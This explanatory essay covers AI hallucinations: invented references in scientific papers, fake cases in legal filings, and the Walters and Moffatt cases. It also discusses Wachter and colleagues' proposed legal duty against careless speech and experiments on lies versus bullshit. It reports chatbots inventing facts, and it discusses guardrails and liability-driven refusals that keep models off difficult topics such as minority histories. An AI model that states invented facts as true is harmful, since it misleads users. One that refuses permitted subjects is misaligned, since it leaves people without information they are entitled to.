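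Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references, taken from 2.5 million papers, in large bibliographic databases and then in Google Scholar. Some references always fail to match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, and the share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers attributed any later increase to language models. If 1 per cent of references failed to match before ChatGPT and 1.4 per cent do now, they would attribute 0.4 per cent of references to the models. This method doesn't require them to decide whether a particular reference was invented.

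By August 2025, an estimated 0.27 per cent of references were invented in PubMed Central, a library of biomedical papers, compared with 0.39 per cent on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. Assuming these trends continued to the end of the year, the researchers estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four collections. Their estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is 8,140, twice what Topaz's team found there over about three years. One likely reason is that the *Lancet* audit, according to Practical Neurology, excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which invented references may well lack.

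Neither method shows how a particular reference got into a paper. Topaz and his co-authors list three possible causes: deliberate misconduct, uncritical use of AI, and paper mills, which sell manufactured articles. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that AI is a cause. Across scientific subfields, the rate of invented references correlated at 0.44 with estimated use of language models in writing. Researchers whose papers had unmatched references also tended to have published much less before, so they may have been less able to recognise that a title was wrong.

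The usual safeguards missed most of the invented references. The researchers estimate that 78.8 per cent passed arXiv's moderation, and when they traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3 per cent were still there. Moderators don't routinely check reference lists. arXiv has since begun banning researchers for a year if a submission contains hallucinated references, according to Science and Culture Today's *In Science Research, a Plague of Phony Citations Generated by AI* (2026), which quotes *Nature*.

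Newer models may give people fewer invented references to pass on. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature* but not peer reviewed, in which researchers repeated published tests on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newer ones almost never cited nonexistent sources. But Columbia Nursing's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) describes a September 2026 preprint in which Topaz's team found that 26 models invented 55 per cent of the medical references they had to supply. The two results need not conflict, because the models and the requests probably differed. Topaz also points out that researchers don't always use the newest models.

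### Consultants and news

Nobody keeps a comparable record for consultancy reports, so the main evidence is individual cases. In 2023, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG complained in the Australian Senate about a document generated by Google's chatbot Bard that accused companies of involvement in scandals that never happened. A Senate committee admitted that it had not checked the document. In June 2026, KPMG's own published report about AI turned out to contain AI hallucinations, according to Hale (2026), *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*.

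Testers have also audited chatbots' answers about the news. According to Elite Content Marketer, a marketing site that collects such statistics, the false-claim rate found by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, rose from 18 to 35 per cent in the year to August 2025 and then fell to 28.79 per cent in January 2026. These audits measure how much false material chatbots make available to pass on, but not whether people repeat it.

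### Negligent or indifferent

A hotel clerk who types a guest's question about a museum's hours into a chatbot and reads out the reply may believe that the chatbot looked up the hours. If he should have known better, he is negligent. He is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense only if he doesn't care whether the reply is right, as long as the guest is satisfied.

The words he reads out are the same in each case, so one has to look at what he does when somebody hands him the leaflet. In court, the other side does this by pointing out that a case doesn't exist. Vaquill's summaries of several orders describe what the lawyers did next:

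- In *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023), the lawyer noticed the errors ahead of the hearing but said nothing to the judge, and he put the blame on an intern who was not responsible. By then he was lying. He received a suspension of a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.
- In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, someone deleted the invented cases from the filing but left in the statements of law that the cases had supported. The court called this a coverup.
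- In *Mata*, Judge Castel found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements.

*Couvrette* looks most like bullshit, because the claims stayed the same after the evidence for them was gone. Conscious avoidance is slightly different, because a person who takes care not to find out usually suspects the truth and sees it as a threat, while Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether the cases are real.

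A repeated mistake is harder to interpret. Masnick reports in *ai hallucinations*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. The lawyers may not have cared whether the cases were real, or they may have cared but trusted the same tool again.

A lawyer who cites cases he hasn't read misleads the court about his own diligence, even if he believes the cases are real. By signing the brief he presents himself as someone who has checked the law, which resembles the pretence that Frankfurt thought distinctive of bullshit. But he knows he hasn't read the cases, so the false impression is closer to ordinary deception, though he may only have been negligent about the law itself.

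Some careful people also pass on botshit. Topaz began his audit after an AI tool he was using to polish a commentary inserted a nonexistent reference. He knew that such tools invent sources and had checked his references, but he didn't notice this one until a journal editor queried it, according to 林's (2026) interview with him, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. It would be unreasonable to call him indifferent to truth. People representing themselves in court, the largest group in the American entries, also have a strong interest in whether the cases they cite exist, because a judge who finds that one doesn't may stop believing the rest of what they say. Many of them may not have known that a chatbot could invent a case.

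That excuse weakens with time. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course: "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse." A lawyer who filed unchecked citations in early 2023 could plausibly have mistaken ChatGPT for a search engine, but one who does it now has probably heard of the danger and decided not to spend time checking.

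People's requests to a chatbot can reveal as much about their concern for truth as whether they check its replies. Info Data's *Il numero di citazioni false presenti negli studi scientifici pubblicati* (2026) reports that, according to Topaz, invented references most often enter papers when an author has already stated a fact and asks the tool for a citation to support it. Such an author may sincerely believe the statement but wants the reference for its appearance, so any plausible title would do. GSMinfo reports that a British police officer went further. He gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of conversations with a woman whose former husband had threatened her and her children with a knife, and asked it to write her a tough, emotional victim statement that would move the judge. Like Frankfurt's advertisers, he sought words for their effect, and this is true even if the statement contained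 no errors.

The science audits give a rough idea of how common each attitude is. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references mostly appear one or a few at a time among many real ones, as one would expect if authors accepted a chatbot's suggestions without checking each one. Topaz's team found the same in a later audit of 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, engineering and computing, where most of the 619 affected papers had one or two. But 27 had five or more, and together these contained over a third of the invented references. One cancer-surgery paper in the biomedical audit had 18 among the 30 references that the team could check. An author could miss one invented title through negligence, but it is hard to see how anyone who cared whether the sources existed could miss 18.

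## Careless speech and a legal duty to tell the truth

Courts can punish a lawyer who files invented citations because lawyers have a professional duty to check what they cite. The company whose chatbot produced them usually has no such duty. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) of the Oxford Internet Institute asked in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* whether European law imposes such a duty on the company. They found scattered duties that rarely bind companies, and proposed a new duty to limit what they call careless speech.

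### What careless speech is

Careless speech, in their words, "lacks appropriate care for truth". For language models the definition has two parts. The text must answer a prompt that calls for facts, in a form that an average user would reasonably take to be true. "What is the best way to cook a steak?" is such a prompt, because a good answer refers to real cooking techniques. The text must also have at least one of seven faults:

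- It contains false or invented facts.
- It relies on one viewpoint where others are well established.
- It leaves out context that readers need, even if every statement is true.
- It gives no sign of uncertainty.
- It cites no sources.
- It cites sources that it does not draw on.
- It summarises its sources inaccurately.

Wachter and colleagues worry more about small errors and omissions that only an expert would notice than about obvious hallucinations.

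The definition of careless speech, unlike that of a lie, doesn't depend on what the speaker believes or intends. Careless speech can consist entirely of true statements, as paltering does, because missing context counts as careless. Wachter and colleagues say that only people can care about anything, so they attribute the carelessness to the decisions of the companies that build the models. Bergstrom and Ogbunu likewise attribute the intention behind chatbot bullshit to those decisions.

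Disinformation differs from careless speech in its purpose. EU policy defines it as false or misleading content that is spread to deceive people or to gain money or political advantage, and that may harm the public. Misinformation is false content that people share without meaning harm. Careless speech is closer to misinformation, but it is usually subtler and takes longer to do damage. The term comes from Hyvönen, who used it in 2018 for political talk meant to spread confusion and stop debate. Wachter and colleagues leave that purpose out of their definition because AI companies presumably do not want to stop debate.

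They think Frankfurt's concept of bullshit would describe a model with no guardrails, fine-tuning or RLHF. Developers adjust current models partly towards truth, so these models are not wholly unconcerned with it and do not produce only bullshit. Yet their paper also accuses the industry of a "functional disregard for truth". Both remarks can be right if developers pursue truth alongside other goals, such as helpfulness and profit, and often put those first. The concept of careless speech can therefore apply to a chatbot whether or not it is indifferent to truth.

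The resulting definition of careless speech is very broad. The chatbot that correctly told the student that Frankfurt's essay first appeared in *Raritan* gave no source, so its answer counts as careless speech if the definition is read literally. Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about particular cases. Such disagreement is tolerable when the concept is used to describe a problem, but it would cause trouble in a statute.

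### Two meanings of ground truth

Developers use the term "ground truth" for the data against which they measure a model's accuracy. Wachter and colleagues object that for language models, accuracy in this sense often means agreement with training text that nobody has consistently checked, so the answers reflect a rough consensus of public sources. They contrast this with outside validation, for example by experts or authoritative sources.

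Wachter and colleagues call language models "incidental truth tellers" and argue that their design makes careless speech inevitable. The argument is strong for next-token prediction but weaker for models that look things up or that developers have trained against checked answers, as in TruthRL. Such training is a form of outside validation, similar to what Wachter and colleagues recommend. It helps least with disputed or changing subjects, where there may be no agreed answer to train against.

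### Harms too small to sue over

Wachter and colleagues distinguish two harms of careless speech. The first, which they call the harm of being misinformed, is that a reader may form a false belief. The second is society's slower loss of shared knowledge and of careful ways to test claims.

If a chatbot gives 100,000 people a slightly wrong account of a treaty and each wastes ten minutes as a result, they lose almost 17,000 hours in total, but no one loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer. Wachter and colleagues compare such harms to environmental damage, which may also be spread too thinly for any one person to have a claim.

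They describe two ways the harm could grow. A model trained on frequency repeats the majority's account of history more often than minority accounts, and its output then becomes training text for later models. Guardrails can add to the harm if they make a model refuse to discuss a genocide or violence against a minority.

Errors can also spread through trusted sources. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of the Scots Wikipedia by replacing English words one by one from a dictionary. Few people read the pages, so his work remained online for a long time. Wachter and colleagues showed that ChatGPT, when asked for Scots, treated it as accented English. They expect chatbots to help other enthusiasts write errors that are harder to spot. In programming, models sometimes invent the same software package repeatedly, so an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and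 wait for people to install it.

These examples show how errors could accumulate. Whether they do so on a large scale is an empirical question, and Wachter and colleagues wrote that a full account was impossible so early in the use of language models.

### Truth duties in European human rights law

The survey starts with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU institutions and member states when they apply EU law, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds states. Neither creates a general duty to tell the truth. The Charter protects free expression even when statements are disputable or incorrect. Truth matters mainly when speech damages someone else's rights. For example, a person who damages another's reputation may have to prove the allegation. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled that people have no right to be protected from false content, and it declines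 to settle historical disputes, with exceptions such as Holocaust denial.

Some groups do have duties related to truth. Courts expect journalists to act in good faith and provide reliable information. A UNESCO recommendation allows universities to dismiss researchers who fabricate results, though it does not bind companies. States must ensure that schools teach in an objective, critical and pluralistic way. National laws require archives and libraries to keep accurate records.

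A company that offers a general chatbot does not clearly belong to any of these groups. Wachter and colleagues consider the rules for archives and libraries the most promising model within the law on free expression, because people use chatbots to look up facts. A chatbot built for one purpose is an easier case. A program that assesses patients, for example, does much the same work as a doctor or nurse, so legislators could reasonably extend medical duties to its maker.

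Companies have a right to conduct business, but the EU's Court of Justice allows limits on it in the public interest. For example, it upheld a ban on describing wine as "easily digestible". A legal duty to tell the truth could be another such limit, though supporters would have to show that careless speech is comparable to a risk to public health.

Most existing duties fall on the user. An advertiser who publishes a chatbot's false description of a product is liable just as if an employee had written it.

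### The statutes on AI, platforms and products

Wachter and colleagues then looked at four more specific laws, two of which were still under negotiation when they wrote.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Why they found it insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Companies that make or use AI systems | Notice that a user is talking to a chatbot; technical documentation; risk tests for the largest models | None of these duties concerns whether answers are true |
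| Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines | Action against illegal content; the largest must also reduce risks such as disinformation | A company whose model writes the text is not a neutral host |
| Product Liability Directive (then a draft) | Manufacturers and others in the supply chain | Compensation for damage from defective products, without proof of fault | Covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not false beliefs |
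| AI Liability Directive (proposed) | Companies that make or use AI systems | Easier proof for people who claim that an AI system harmed them | No truth duty exists for a company to breach |

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, respect copyright and report energy use. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also evaluate their models, test them with deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Wachter and colleagues thought regulators might eventually count disinformation as a systemic risk, but probably not careless speech.

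The Digital Services Act applies to chatbots indirectly. If a very large search engine or social network builds a chatbot into its service, its duties under the Act continue, and it may lose the legal protection that neutral hosts enjoy. But the Act's ideas of harm fit careless speech poorly, because they concern matters such as elections, public health and violence.

Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, if a company had broken a relevant duty, such as one in the AI Act, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. The AI Act contains no duty to tell the truth, so a false answer alone would not have triggered the presumption. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence only for "high-risk" systems, and general-purpose models are not in that category by default.

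### The German autocomplete case

The most useful precedent that Wachter and colleagues found predates chatbots. In 2011 the chairman of a food supplement company sued Google because its search box suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed his name. Neither suggestion had any basis in fact. He lost twice, but in 2013 the German Federal Court of Justice held that the suggestions infringed his personality rights.

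The court knew that Google's program based its suggestions largely on what other people had searched for, but held that users still expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name they typed. It also held that the suggestions were Google's own content because its program had produced them. Google did not have to filter every suggestion in advance, but once somebody told it about an infringement, it had to prevent similar ones.

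A chatbot also generates its text statistically, and its users have a stronger reason to expect facts, so the comparison is persuasive for false statements about people. It gives little support to a legal duty covering careless speech in general. The claimant won because his reputation was damaged, which doesn't happen to anyone when a chatbot gets a treaty wrong, and the duty began only when he complained.

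### The proposed duty

Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty to minimise careless speech. The duty would apply to providers of general-purpose models, of models built for one purpose, and of commercial products that use them. According to the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, companies would have to put truthfulness ahead of persuasiveness, helpfulness and profit.

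The measures in the announcement would have companies disclose their training data and the limits of their models, explain how they fine-tune them, and build fact checking and confidence scores into the models' answers. The paper adds that models should draw on diverse and representative sources, and that companies should report to public institutions and civil society on how they achieve this.

The duty concerns how a model supports and qualifies its claims, and no single public or private body would decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who described the conditions for a fair search for truth, such as participants' freedom to question each other's claims. Companies would consult local people about contentious topics. Wachter and colleagues welcomed an OpenAI grant programme for public input, but wanted the public to take part in the fine-tuning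 itself, so that companies could not control the process alone.

### European law by December 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The European Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Some lawmakers and member states tried to save it but failed (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, 2025). In July 2025 the Commission decided to withdraw the proposal, and it published the notice on 6 October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

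A year later, members of the European Parliament were arguing about a replacement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the centrist parties disagreed about bringing the rules back.

Italy has meanwhile adopted some of the same tools. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, lets people harmed by an AI system obtain evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the company's insurer directly. These tools make harm easier to prove, but they do not make a false belief a harm that the law compensates.

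The new Product Liability Directive did become law. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software and AI systems as products, including those supplied over the internet. Claimants need not prove fault, but they must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts may presume some of this, for instance when a company refuses to disclose evidence. But Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says that information, such as media content and e-books, does not count as a product. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) likewise says that "mere digital content" stays outside the directive.

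It is unclear how this exclusion applies to a chatbot, which is a software product that produces information. One could argue that a wrong dosage is a defect in the software, or that it is only bad information, like a misprint in a book. Compensation also depends on the kind of damage, and financial loss alone is not enough. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of non-professional data among the new grounds for compensation. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

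A patient who falls ill after following a chatbot's advice might therefore have a claim, if a court treats the advice as a defect. The student who cited a nonexistent article and the 100,000 people misled about the treaty would not. Wachter and colleagues predicted a similar outcome for careless speech based on the draft.

Protection will also differ between countries for some time. Germany had taken significant steps to adopt the directive by late October 2026, while Spain was at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Matheson found no published draft of the Irish legislation on 4 December. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products too, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

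The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The accompanying code of practice names four systemic risks for the largest models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include subtle inaccuracy. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not add a duty to tell the truth.

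### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, apparently brought the first American defamation suit over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, suspected the reply was wrong and found within 90 minutes that it was. Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court.

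The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported that Judge Tracie Cason at first let the case proceed, without giving detailed reasons. In May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes these grounds as independent.

The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as stating actual facts. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

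Another ground was fault. In defamation, a publisher is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable publisher would. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Walters's lawyer had argued that "a prudent man" would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, according to the ABA Journal. Judge Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise OpenAI would be strictly liable, meaning liable for every error however careful it was. As a public figure, Walters also had to meet a stricter test of fault, and he failed that too.

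The remaining ground was damage, since Walters admitted that he had suffered none.

The judge's reasoning depends heavily on the reader having been unusually sceptical. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, says the case is too weak to teach much. Goldman, a law professor, adds that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to prevent liability, such suits are pointless. AEI, a think tank, sees this as a useful incentive for companies to be open about their products' errors.

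A general warning is a poor form of openness, however, because it applies equally to answers the model is likely to get right and answers it is guessing. A hedge on only the doubtful answers would be more informative. Wachter and colleagues also found companies advertising the reliability that their warnings disclaimed. Microsoft, for example, invited people to use Bing to "Get an actual answer" while warning that its responses could be inaccurate. The German court, by contrast, protected the claimant even though users could know that the suggestions came from other people's searches.

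### Cases with an actual loss

A claimant who relied on a chatbot and lost money is in a better position. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

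In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

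The tribunal found against Air Canada because the company had invited a customer to rely on an answer about its own rules, which it could easily have checked. The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked or whether it was indifferent to truth. The maker of a general chatbot has a better excuse, since it cannot check every answer on every subject. The hotel clerk in the museum example and his employer would still be closer to Air Canada's position than to OpenAI's.

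Several newer American suits address weaknesses in Walters's case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after Google's AI search summaries said the state's attorney general was suing it. The company claims that this was false and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta the same year because its chatbot said he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. He said the false statements continued after he complained. Meta settled, so no court decided whether its response to his complaint was adequate.

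### False facts and data protection

European data protection law imposes something close to a duty of truth on private companies. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate and, where necessary, up to date. In 2024 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained under this rule that OpenAI's ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI said it could not correct the error. In 2025 it complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of murdering two of his children. The story included real details of his family and home town.

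Kalai and Vempala's theorem about arbitrary facts such as birthdays is no defence to the first complaint, because OpenAI could have had the finished product look up the date or answer "I don't know". The complaints allege a breach of the law but do not establish one. The accuracy rule also covers only personal data, so it usually does not apply to a false statement about a treaty.

### Reckless disregard and indifference

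The stricter test that Walters failed comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A public official who sues for defamation must show that the defendant made the statement knowing it was false or "with reckless disregard of whether it was false or not". American lawyers call this "actual malice", though it does not require ill will. Courts later extended the test to public figures, while private individuals usually need to prove only negligence.

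The phrase "reckless disregard" resembles Frankfurt's description of the bullshitter, but the legal test is narrower. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must have actually had serious doubts about whether the statement was true. Failing to investigate is not enough, even if a reasonably prudent person would have investigated. Publishers can lose if they made the story up, or if it is so improbable that only a reckless person would print it. The Court later held that deliberately avoiding the truth can also be evidence of actual malice.

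Suppose each of the hotel clerks falsely tells a guest that a famous chef went to prison for fraud. The liar meets the test because he knows the claim is false. The sincere clerk, who read it in a reliable newspaper, does not. The negligent clerk, who confused two chefs, would be liable only if the chef were a private person. The bullshitting clerk's case is harder. If he invented the conviction to entertain the guest, a court could infer recklessness. If he repeated gossip without ever wondering whether it was true, the chef might lose, because recklessness requires serious doubts and the clerk was too indifferent to have any.

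The test is even harder to apply to a chatbot, because it depends on whether the people who run the company had doubts. They know that some answers are false, but nobody at the company had seen the sentence about Walters before ChatGPT wrote it. OpenAI's lawyers, Gibson Dunn (2025), stressed the lack of evidence that the company knew of the risk or recklessly disregarded it. Judge Cason also relied on OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, and Goldman thinks she implied that such efforts rule out actual malice.

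A complaint can change this, because once a person has told a company about a specific falsehood, its staff may have serious doubts about that statement. If they could block it and do nothing, the claim of recklessness is much stronger. This makes Starbuck's allegation more promising than Walters's. The duty in the German ruling also begins with a complaint.

Evidence about a model's internal beliefs would not easily replace evidence of human doubts. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers could. A claimant might argue that a company has been warned if it calculates these probabilities and presents a doubtful answer as plain fact. But if courts accepted that argument, companies could reduce their legal risk by not calculating the probabilities, which might make chatbots less honest about their uncertainty.

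### Free expression and official truth

One objection to the proposed duty is that it restricts speech. False statements are especially well protected in the United States, where the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) struck down a law against lying about military medals. Wachter and colleagues can reply that their duty applies to the design of a commercial product. Users could still say and publish what they liked, and the law already restricts what companies say in advertisements.

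Despite that reply, the duty would still affect what users can read. A company that fears liability can make its model refuse to discuss difficult subjects, since a refusal contains no false claims. Wachter and colleagues criticise existing guardrails for erasing minority histories in this way. The duty they propose could make the problem worse unless a regulator also treated unnecessary refusals as a failure.

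Another objection is that somebody would have to define the truth, and a government might abuse that power. The proposal leaves the definition to procedures, and Mittelstadt argues in the University of Oxford's announcement that the present arrangement is already risky, because a few companies choose which sources count as reliable. This is a good reply to the charge that the duty creates an official truth, but a company must still decide which debates deserve several viewpoints. Representing different schools of philosophy is sensible, but giving space to people who deny that a vaccine works would make an answer less accurate. In a country with a censored press, a duty to consult public institutions could also force companies to repeat the government's position.

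### Cost, vagueness and negligence

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin complains that the proposal does not make clear what developers would have to do. The word "minimise" sets no level of error, and a company cannot prove that it has minimised omissions. Some of the seven faults are easier to turn into rules. An inspector could count invented references, check whether linked sources support the text, or test how often a model answers incorrectly. A duty limited to such faults would be easier to enforce, but it would miss many of the subtle omissions that concern Wachter and colleagues most.

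The duty would cost money, and they do not estimate how much. They argue that the public interest can justify limits on business, as it does for the environment and public health. The duty would also have drawbacks for users, since a model trained to make fewer errors may also give fewer correct answers, as in the TruthRL experiments. Reporting and consultation would probably burden small developers more than large ones. Negligence law also favors large developers. Goldman points out that OpenAI more or less sets the standard by which courts judge its conduct.

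Ordinary negligence law may already suffice. It worked in *Moffatt*, where there was an identifiable customer, a definite loss and a company that could easily have given correct information. It might also help Wolf River Electric, if the company can prove that it lost contracts and show what care Google should have taken. Walters's failed claim does not show that negligence law is too weak, because he admitted that he had suffered no harm.

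Negligence law is not designed for harm that no individual can claim. Regulators deal with river pollution partly because each person downstream may lose too little to sue, and careless speech would need similar regulation if it erodes shared knowledge. The strongest argument for the new duty therefore depends on whether careless speech does cumulative harm. Requirements to cite real sources and admit uncertainty are easier to defend, because they would help individual users even if that harm turned out to be small.

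## Whether indifference does more harm to knowledge than lying

Wachter and her colleagues want a new legal duty because they think many small, unintended errors can add up to serious damage. Frankfurt made the broader claim that indifference to truth is a worse threat than lying, whoever is speaking.

### Frankfurt's reason

Frankfurt compares the honest person and the liar to players on opposite sides of the same game. Both respond to the facts as they understand them, one to report them and the other to hide them. The bullshitter ignores the facts, and Frankfurt thinks that someone who keeps asserting whatever suits him may gradually lose the normal habit of paying attention to how things are. Lying has less of this effect, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid telling it.

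This argument is about what bullshitting does to the speaker. The claim that people who listen to bullshitters end up with worse beliefs than people who listen to liars is a separate one, and either could be true without the other. A salesman might lose all interest in the facts and find that nobody believes him. Another might mislead thousands of customers and still be careful about the facts when he does his accounts.

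The philosopher Regan Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, doubts the claim about speakers. He imagines Edwina, who helps make a television advertisement for an unproven weight-loss pill and never wonders whether the pill works. Her indifference is "local", since she may care a great deal about baseball or German poetry. Her work also keeps her attentive to some facts, because she has to find out exactly what her audience will believe. Frankfurt's argument needs a "global" indifference that spreads through a person's whole thinking. Reitsma has met people somewhat like that, but he thinks they are much rarer than ordinary bullshitters. Neither he nor Frankfurt offers data, so this remains a disagreement about what seems psychologically likely.

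The claim about speakers hardly applies to a language model, which has no habit of attending to the facts and so can't lose one, but the claim about hearers does apply because it concerns what people come to believe.

### Why a lie might do more damage

Indifferent speech is often true, whereas a liar tries to say something false. Suppose a museum is open every day except Monday, and hotel guests ask the clerks about each day equally often. A bullshitting clerk who always says "open", because guests like to hear it, is right six times out of seven, while a clerk who lies every time is always wrong. Liars also choose what to lie about and, as Frankfurt notes, fit the falsehood to the truths around it, which should make it harder to notice.

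A defender of Frankfurt could reply that a liar's answers contain information. A guest who learns that the second clerk always lies can reverse his answers and be right every time, but gains nothing from asking the first clerk, who says "open" every day. But this works only for yes-or-no questions and with a liar who never tells the truth. Most liars tell the truth most of the time, which is why people believe them.

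Reitsma gives two more reasons to think that people defend themselves less well against bullshit than against lies. Others can quote a liar's false statement back at him, but someone who only hinted at the falsehood can deny having said it. People also tend to resent lies but tolerate bullshit. However, Reitsma defines bullshit as deceptive insinuation, so his point about hints covers paltering by someone who knows the facts, but not a chatbot that flatly states an invented date.

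He also doubts that anyone can divide up the harm. Edwina has two colleagues, Ed and Winnie, who know that nobody has properly tested the pill. Ed tells an outright lie when asked about it, and Winnie never has to because nobody asks her. All three made the advertisement, and no one could work out how much of the customers' wasted money to blame on each. In an experiment, though, researchers can keep the message the same and change only what people learn about its source.

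### Experiments on liars and bullshitters

John Petrocelli, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, has run several such experiments. They test what he calls the "insidious bullshit hypothesis," which is that people judge bullshit less harshly than lies and that bullshit does more harm.

An early study, Petrocelli's *Bullshitting and persuasion* (2021), compared bullshit with evidence-based argument, not with lying. Participants read strong or weak arguments from a speaker who presented them either as based on evidence or as a bullshitter would. Bullshitting could help when the arguments were weak, but it made strong arguments less persuasive. Petrocelli suggests that a bullshitting manner leads people to rely on superficial cues, while talk of evidence leads them to weigh the arguments. If so, bullshitting mainly benefits people whose arguments are weak.

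Petrocelli, Seta and Seta (2023) compared the effects of lying and bullshitting directly in *Lies and bullshit*. Participants read an advertisement for a fictitious gluten-free pizza and then learned that the advertiser was a known liar or a known bullshitter. The researchers measured attitudes to the pizza immediately and again 14 days later. Over that time, attitudes in both groups shifted towards the advertisement. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, and usually explain it by the fact that people remember a message better than their reason for doubting it. Participants who had heard about a bullshitter liked the pizza more at both times than those who had heard about a liar. After 14 days, the attitudes of the bullshitter group did not differ significantly from those of a control group.

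This does not show that the influence of bullshit grows faster than that of lies. Petrocelli and colleagues say their data do not suggest that the two warnings faded at different rates. The warning about a bullshitter was weaker from the start, which is fairly reasonable, because a known liar's praise is evidence against a pizza, while a known bullshitter's praise is no evidence either way.

The same doubt applies to the first of three newer experiments that Dolan (2026) describes in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*. Petrocelli, Elijah Rice and Joseph Curran had 204 students rate how likely 42 statements, half of them false, were to be true. The students believed an average person most, a bullshitter less and a liar least, which is a sensible order. To show that the bullshitter did more harm, the researchers would need evidence that students who thought they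 were reading a bullshitter were worse at telling true statements from false ones, but Dolan's account gives only the overall ratings.

The other two experiments used repetition, which should not affect a careful reader's judgement. People tend to rate a statement as more truthful when they have seen it before, a bias called the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants.

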